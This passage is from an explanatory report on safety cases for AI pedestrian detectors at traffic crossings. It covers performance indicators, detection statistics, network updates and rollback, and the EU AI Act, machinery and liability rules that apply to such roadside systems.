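| A miss or a dead camera leaves the ordinary timing unchanged | Main evidence: analysis of the controller, tests with the camera disconnected or sending false data | Signal logs can reveal a violation |
| The ordinary timing is adequate without the detector | Main evidence: crossing width and measured walking speeds | Can reveal that the timing or the walking speeds have changed |
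| An extension never overlaps a conflicting green | Main evidence: controller analysis, conflict monitor tests | Adds little |
| The detector finds at least 85% of slow pedestrians in every group | Staged crossings for rare groups | Main evidence, with independent video |
| Longer phases create no danger elsewhere, such as queues across a railway | Traffic model | Queue lengths, drivers passing red signals |
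| Staff notice a serious loss of performance within a month | Main evidence: artificial faults in recorded video | Confirms that the checks still run |
| People do not come to rely on the extension | Little is possible before opening | Main evidence: when people set out, before and after |

Monitoring is the main evidence for only two of the seven claims. The promise that nobody will be less safe depends mostly on the controller and the ordinary signal timing, which engineers can analyse without knowing how well the network recognises people. Years of clean signal logs would add little evidence for that promise, because the camera may never have failed in a way that would expose a fault in the controller.

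The claim about ordinary timing is the easiest to invalidate by accident. Suppose a year later a traffic engineer shortens the ordinary crossing time by two seconds, reasoning that the detector now accommodates slow walkers. The 100 people a month whom it misses would then have less time to cross than before the city installed it, even though the detector has not changed. Any change to the signal timing should therefore trigger a review of the safety case.

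The detection claim needs results for different conditions as well as different people. Salvi and colleagues include an assurance case for a car that links the detector's error rate in each group of similar conditions to the safety of the driving function. To the observed error rate γ in a group of n examples they add an allowance for sampling error, which at 95% confidence is

Δ = 1.96 × √(γ(1 − γ)/n).

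If reviewers see the detector miss 4 of 40 slow pedestrians on wet nights, the miss rate is 10% and the allowance for sampling error is 9.3 percentage points. The city can then claim only that the detector finds about 81% of slow pedestrians on wet nights, below the 85% in the safety case. With 40 misses among 400 pedestrians, it could claim 87%. Until it has that many examples, it should exclude wet nights from the operating conditions or lower the claim.

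### Indicators that test a claim

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It sets no pass mark for detection but requires safety performance indicators. Philip Koopman, the standard's principal author, describes these as measurements with a threshold attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or no longer has enough support, even if nobody has been hurt.

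A service target such as 99% availability is not linked to a safety claim in this way. If the camera at the crossing fails for a night and the ordinary timing continues, the system may miss the target even though the claim about failed cameras still holds. A dirty lens can make the detection claim false while the system still meets its target.

Availability can become a safety performance indicator when a claim depends on it. Slow pedestrians get no extension during an outage, so the share who get one is the detection rate multiplied by availability. With a 90% detection rate, availability must be at least 94.4% to keep that share at or above 85%. A five-day outage in a 30-day month would lower it to 75%.

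Reviewers could check detection each month by watching independent video until they have seen 100 slow pedestrians, then investigating if the detector missed 16 or more. If the true miss rate is 10%, this would cause a false alarm in about 4% of months, or about one every two years. If the miss rate doubled to 20%, the first monthly check would have about an 87% chance of revealing it.

This indicator would protect a small group poorly. If five of the 100 people use wheelchairs and the detector misses all five, the expected total rises only from 10 to 14.5, and the alarm would sound in roughly one month in three. The claim covers every group, so wheelchair users need their own indicator, probably based on staged crossings.

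The city also has to decide in advance what happens when an indicator breaches its threshold. It could repair the detector, narrow the operating conditions or switch the extension off. It could also weaken the claim, but only if the crossing would still be acceptably safe under the weaker one. Changing the threshold because the result was inconvenient would make the indicator useless as a check on the claim.

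### Standards for the learned part

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, supplements the vehicle standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for functions that use AI. It covers how to derive safety requirements for an AI component, how to manage its data, and what evidence an assurance argument needs. Its treatment of data is particularly useful because developers have to specify, check and maintain a dataset much as they would software. For the crossing, a data requirement might set a minimum number of different wheelchair users recorded at dusk, which somebody can verify before training starts.

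The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO has to renew, convert or withdraw it after three years, which means by the end of 2027. It applies to road vehicles, so a roadside supplier can borrow its methods but cannot cite compliance as proof that a signal detector is safe.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers AI and functional safety in any industry. As a technical report, it contains no requirements. It classifies AI by its role, from making decisions inside a safety function to having no influence on one, and by how far existing safety standards can cover the technology. A neural network that clears a railway signal by itself has the most demanding role. The walk-extension detector has a much less demanding one if the claims about the controller and the ordinary timing hold, so the safety case also determines how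 much evidence is needed for the AI.

Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements, with separate parts for guidance and examples. ISO and IEC were still drafting it in 2025. Neither document gives an accepted method for calculating a safety integrity level from a network's test results.

### Does writing the argument make a system safer?

A safety case is most useful where no standard lists the hazards and tests, as with roadside units. The city must write down that safety depends on the ordinary timing, which a list of test results would not reveal, and this gives outsiders a specific claim to dispute.

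Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in a 2011 paper that safety cases used in regulation encourage confirmation bias. People asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson prefers analyses that look for ways a system could cause harm, and pointed out that hardly anyone had tested whether safety cases work better than the alternatives.

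The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft supports this criticism. In 2006 the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway after some 30 years of successful flying. They were therefore less careful with the analysis that was supposed to test that assumption.

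Someone trying to confirm the detection claim at the crossing might stop at the monthly figure of 90% and not ask who the other 10% were. The city can assign people outside the project to try to refute such claims, let them choose which video to review, and publish their unresolved objections beside the claims. UL 4600 helps by listing common pitfalls and requiring independent assessment. These measures don't remove the bias entirely, since the reviewers may depend on the same client for their next contract, but they make it harder to leave out inconvenient evidence. Leveson's objection supports beginning with a hazard analysis more strongly than it supports omitting a written argument afterwards.

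### Replacing the neural network

A new network can detect more people overall and still miss some the old one detected. Suppose the supplier tests both on recordings of 1,000 slow pedestrians, and the number detected rises from 900 to 930. The new network may have detected 50 people the old one missed, but missed 20 the old one detected. If most of those 20 use wheelchairs, the claim about every group no longer holds, even though the overall detection rate has improved.

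Even an update that changes only the network's weights affects several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | After the update |
|---|---|
| Controller and conflict monitor tests | Valid if a comparison confirms that nothing else changed |
| Camera position and coverage | Valid |
| Processing times | Repeat the test, because the new software build may run differently |
| Detection rates, overall and by group | Repeat |
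| Alarm limits based on confidence scores or activations | Recalibrate |
| Failure-free operating hours | Start again, unless engineers can justify carrying some over |

Retraining a network can change what its normal internal activations look like. Salvi and colleagues criticise runtime monitors that check these activations for not accounting for this. Their own monitor can continue learning when a new version of the network arrives. Engineers still have to test the updated monitor, because the new version may fail in conditions where the old one was reliable.

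The first check is a regression test, which replays recorded encounters to find anything that used to work and no longer does. The recordings should include every known failure as well as ordinary scenes. SAAM reports that thousands of automated tests run each night in digital models of the factories where Embotech moves new cars without drivers. Such tests can expose a planning error before a car moves, but simulated rain is only as good a test of the detector as its resemblance to real rain allows. If developers repeatedly adjust a network until it passes the same recordings, they will start to fit the network to those recordings, so the city should keep some that the supplier never sees.

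Next, the new network can run at the crossing on live images while only the old network can extend the signal. Reviewers then examine the cases where the two disagree, perhaps 70 a month if the pattern above continues. This takes far less work than watching all the video, but it will not reveal the people both networks miss. The new network should have its own computer, because sharing one could delay the old network while it is still in control.

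Trial running cannot show how people respond to the new network's decisions, so the city should release it in stages. The choice of crossings matters more than their number. Suppose the new version fails at five of the city's 500 crossings because of an unusual camera angle. Ten crossings chosen at random would include at least one of the five only about 10% of the time, and 100 would do so about 67% of the time. A small first stage should therefore include the crossing with the steepest camera angle, the darkest crossing and the one beside the hospital.

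Rollback means restoring the previous version if an indicator crosses its threshold. The city needs to keep the old network, its settings and its alarm limits, and to rehearse restoring them. If a technician has updated the camera's firmware since then, the old network may receive images unlike those it was tested on. If the new version closed a security gap, rollback reopens it, and switching the extension off may be safer.

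### The EU AI Act at a crossing

The EU's AI Act places its main obligations on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed those obligations and changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely to optimise performance or efficiency do not qualify unless their failure would endanger somebody.

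The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the signals as an example of high-risk AI. A platform that only analyses traffic flow, without directly triggering changes, is outside the category. The walk-extension detector seems to be high-risk, because its purpose is to protect slow pedestrians. It could be high-risk in law even if it needs no safety integrity level.

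According to the draft, however, the system is high-risk only if a member state has designated its user as a critical entity under a separate directive on resilience. Different obligations could therefore apply to identical detectors in two cities, although a missed pedestrian is in the same danger in both. The supplier may not know which rules apply, because a designation can be confidential. The European Commission suggests that a critical entity can require compliance in its purchasing terms without revealing its status. A city that isn't designated could include the same terms in its contract.

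The draft is also unclear about maintenance software. Its general criteria include AI that detects a need for maintenance if neglecting it could directly lead to harm, but its road-traffic examples exclude predictive maintenance because other safeguards exist. Software that checks for a dirty lens could therefore be included or excluded. The Commission wrote the draft before the July amendment, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the date for the final version.

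*The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, explains that a supplier cannot avoid the high-risk category with a clause excluding high-risk uses if its marketing promotes those uses. For example, a company could not rely on such a clause if it advertised a "traffic-counting" camera with pictures of it controlling a pedestrian signal.

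The main dates after the amendment are as follows.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on monitoring plans is due |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements begin for road-traffic management |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements begin for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

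If a detector design is on the market before the December 2027 date, existing units can stay in use and the maker can sell more of them until the design changes significantly. If retraining the network counts as a significant change, this rule could discourage a supplier from replacing an old network with one that recognises wheelchair users better. For equipment intended for public authorities, that disincentive ends in 2030.

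Suppliers of high-risk systems will need a plan for monitoring them in service. The amendment replaced a binding template with guidance, which lets suppliers adapt the plan to their products but makes it easier to fill it with uptime figures. A plan built around safety performance indicators would give the authorities much more to examine. Technical standards might have narrowed suppliers' choice, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the only harmonised standard for high-risk systems to have appeared covers quality management.

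Suppliers must also report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 days if someone has died. 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025) lists deaths, serious harm to health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure among these incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system, but for a pedestrian detector the warning would come late. The detector at the invented crossing misses 100 people each month, and its supplier would file no report until one of them was seriously hurt and somebody connected the injury to the detector.

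### Factory systems and the Machinery Regulation

Driverless vehicle movements inside a factory raise questions of machinery law as well as road law. From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The phrase leaves unclear whether this includes a network whose weights stay fixed after training.

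The 2026 amendment moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act that applies the high-risk requirements directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, covering matters such as data, quality management, monitoring and incident reports. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. For about 18 months, factory systems will be under the new machinery law without those additions, though the general duty to make machinery safe will still apply.

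Embotech's certificate under the Machinery Regulation is relevant evidence that its marshalling system is safe, but a buyer needs to know which version of the system and which operating conditions it covers. A certificate for a site where fences keep people out would be weak evidence that the system is safe in a yard where people walk freely.

### A general duty in Great Britain

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect the public from risks created by their work, so far as is reasonably practicable. This duty applies regardless of whether a system uses AI or its operator is a critical entity. A prosecutor has to prove that people were exposed to a risk, but not that anyone was injured. The employer then has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

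This makes monitoring results important to an operator before anyone is hurt. If records show that a level-crossing detector keeps missing low objects, the railway needs a good reason not to act. But the law does not specify what to measure, so two operators can reach different conclusions about what is practicable. The Office of Rail and Road enforces the duty on railways, while on public roads the Health and Safety Executive generally leaves traffic matters to the police and highway authorities.

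### Who answers for a failure

Häfner, Ott and Schmitt (2023) write in *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* that, for automated parking in Germany, the infrastructure provider is liable for an accident if the car was only carrying out the infrastructure's driving instructions. They refer to a catalogue of requirements that Germany's motor transport authority published in October 2022. The principle is reasonable, because the party that decided where the car would go should answer for a bad decision. But two of the three work for BMW, which benefits from this allocation, and their short account does not cover every case. If a car ignored the expiry of its permission to drive, its maker would be the obvious party to blame. German law also makes a car's keeper generally liable to an injured person without proof of fault, whoever pays in the end.

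Responsibility can also shift when someone changes how a product is used. Under the AI Act, a city that connects a traffic-counting camera to a pedestrian signal, making it a high-risk system, takes on the supplier's obligations. The original supplier must then disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. Companies that supply a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and access they will provide. Breaching either duty can lead to a fine.

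Suppose a driverless car enters a blind junction because a roadside unit reported it clear, and hits a cyclist. The duties would probably divide as follows, although courts have had few chances to test this.

| Cause | Who should answer first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The network did not recognise the bicycle in a clear image | Detector supplier | Image and software version |
| The camera had turned or the lens was dirty | Road authority or its maintenance contractor | Inspection and alignment records |
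| The unit was operating outside its approved conditions | Road authority, or the supplier if its instructions were unclear | Weather records and instructions |
| The car accepted an old message | Vehicle maker | Timestamps from both sides |
| The car relied on one unit with no other check | Vehicle maker, together with whoever caused the false report | Both parties' safety cases |

The cyclist should not have to work out which row applies before claiming compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and allows an injured person to claim the full amount from any one of several liable companies, which can then divide the cost among themselves. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and, if the company refuses, will presume that its product was defective.

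Investigators need both the images and the detection log to settle the case in the first row of the table, but a city may delete images within days to protect privacy. The roadside unit could keep a short rolling recording and save it whenever a connected vehicle brakes hard or reports a collision. Before the system opens, the supplier, road authority and vehicle maker would have to agree on this arrangement, who may see the recording, and whose clock to use for timestamps.
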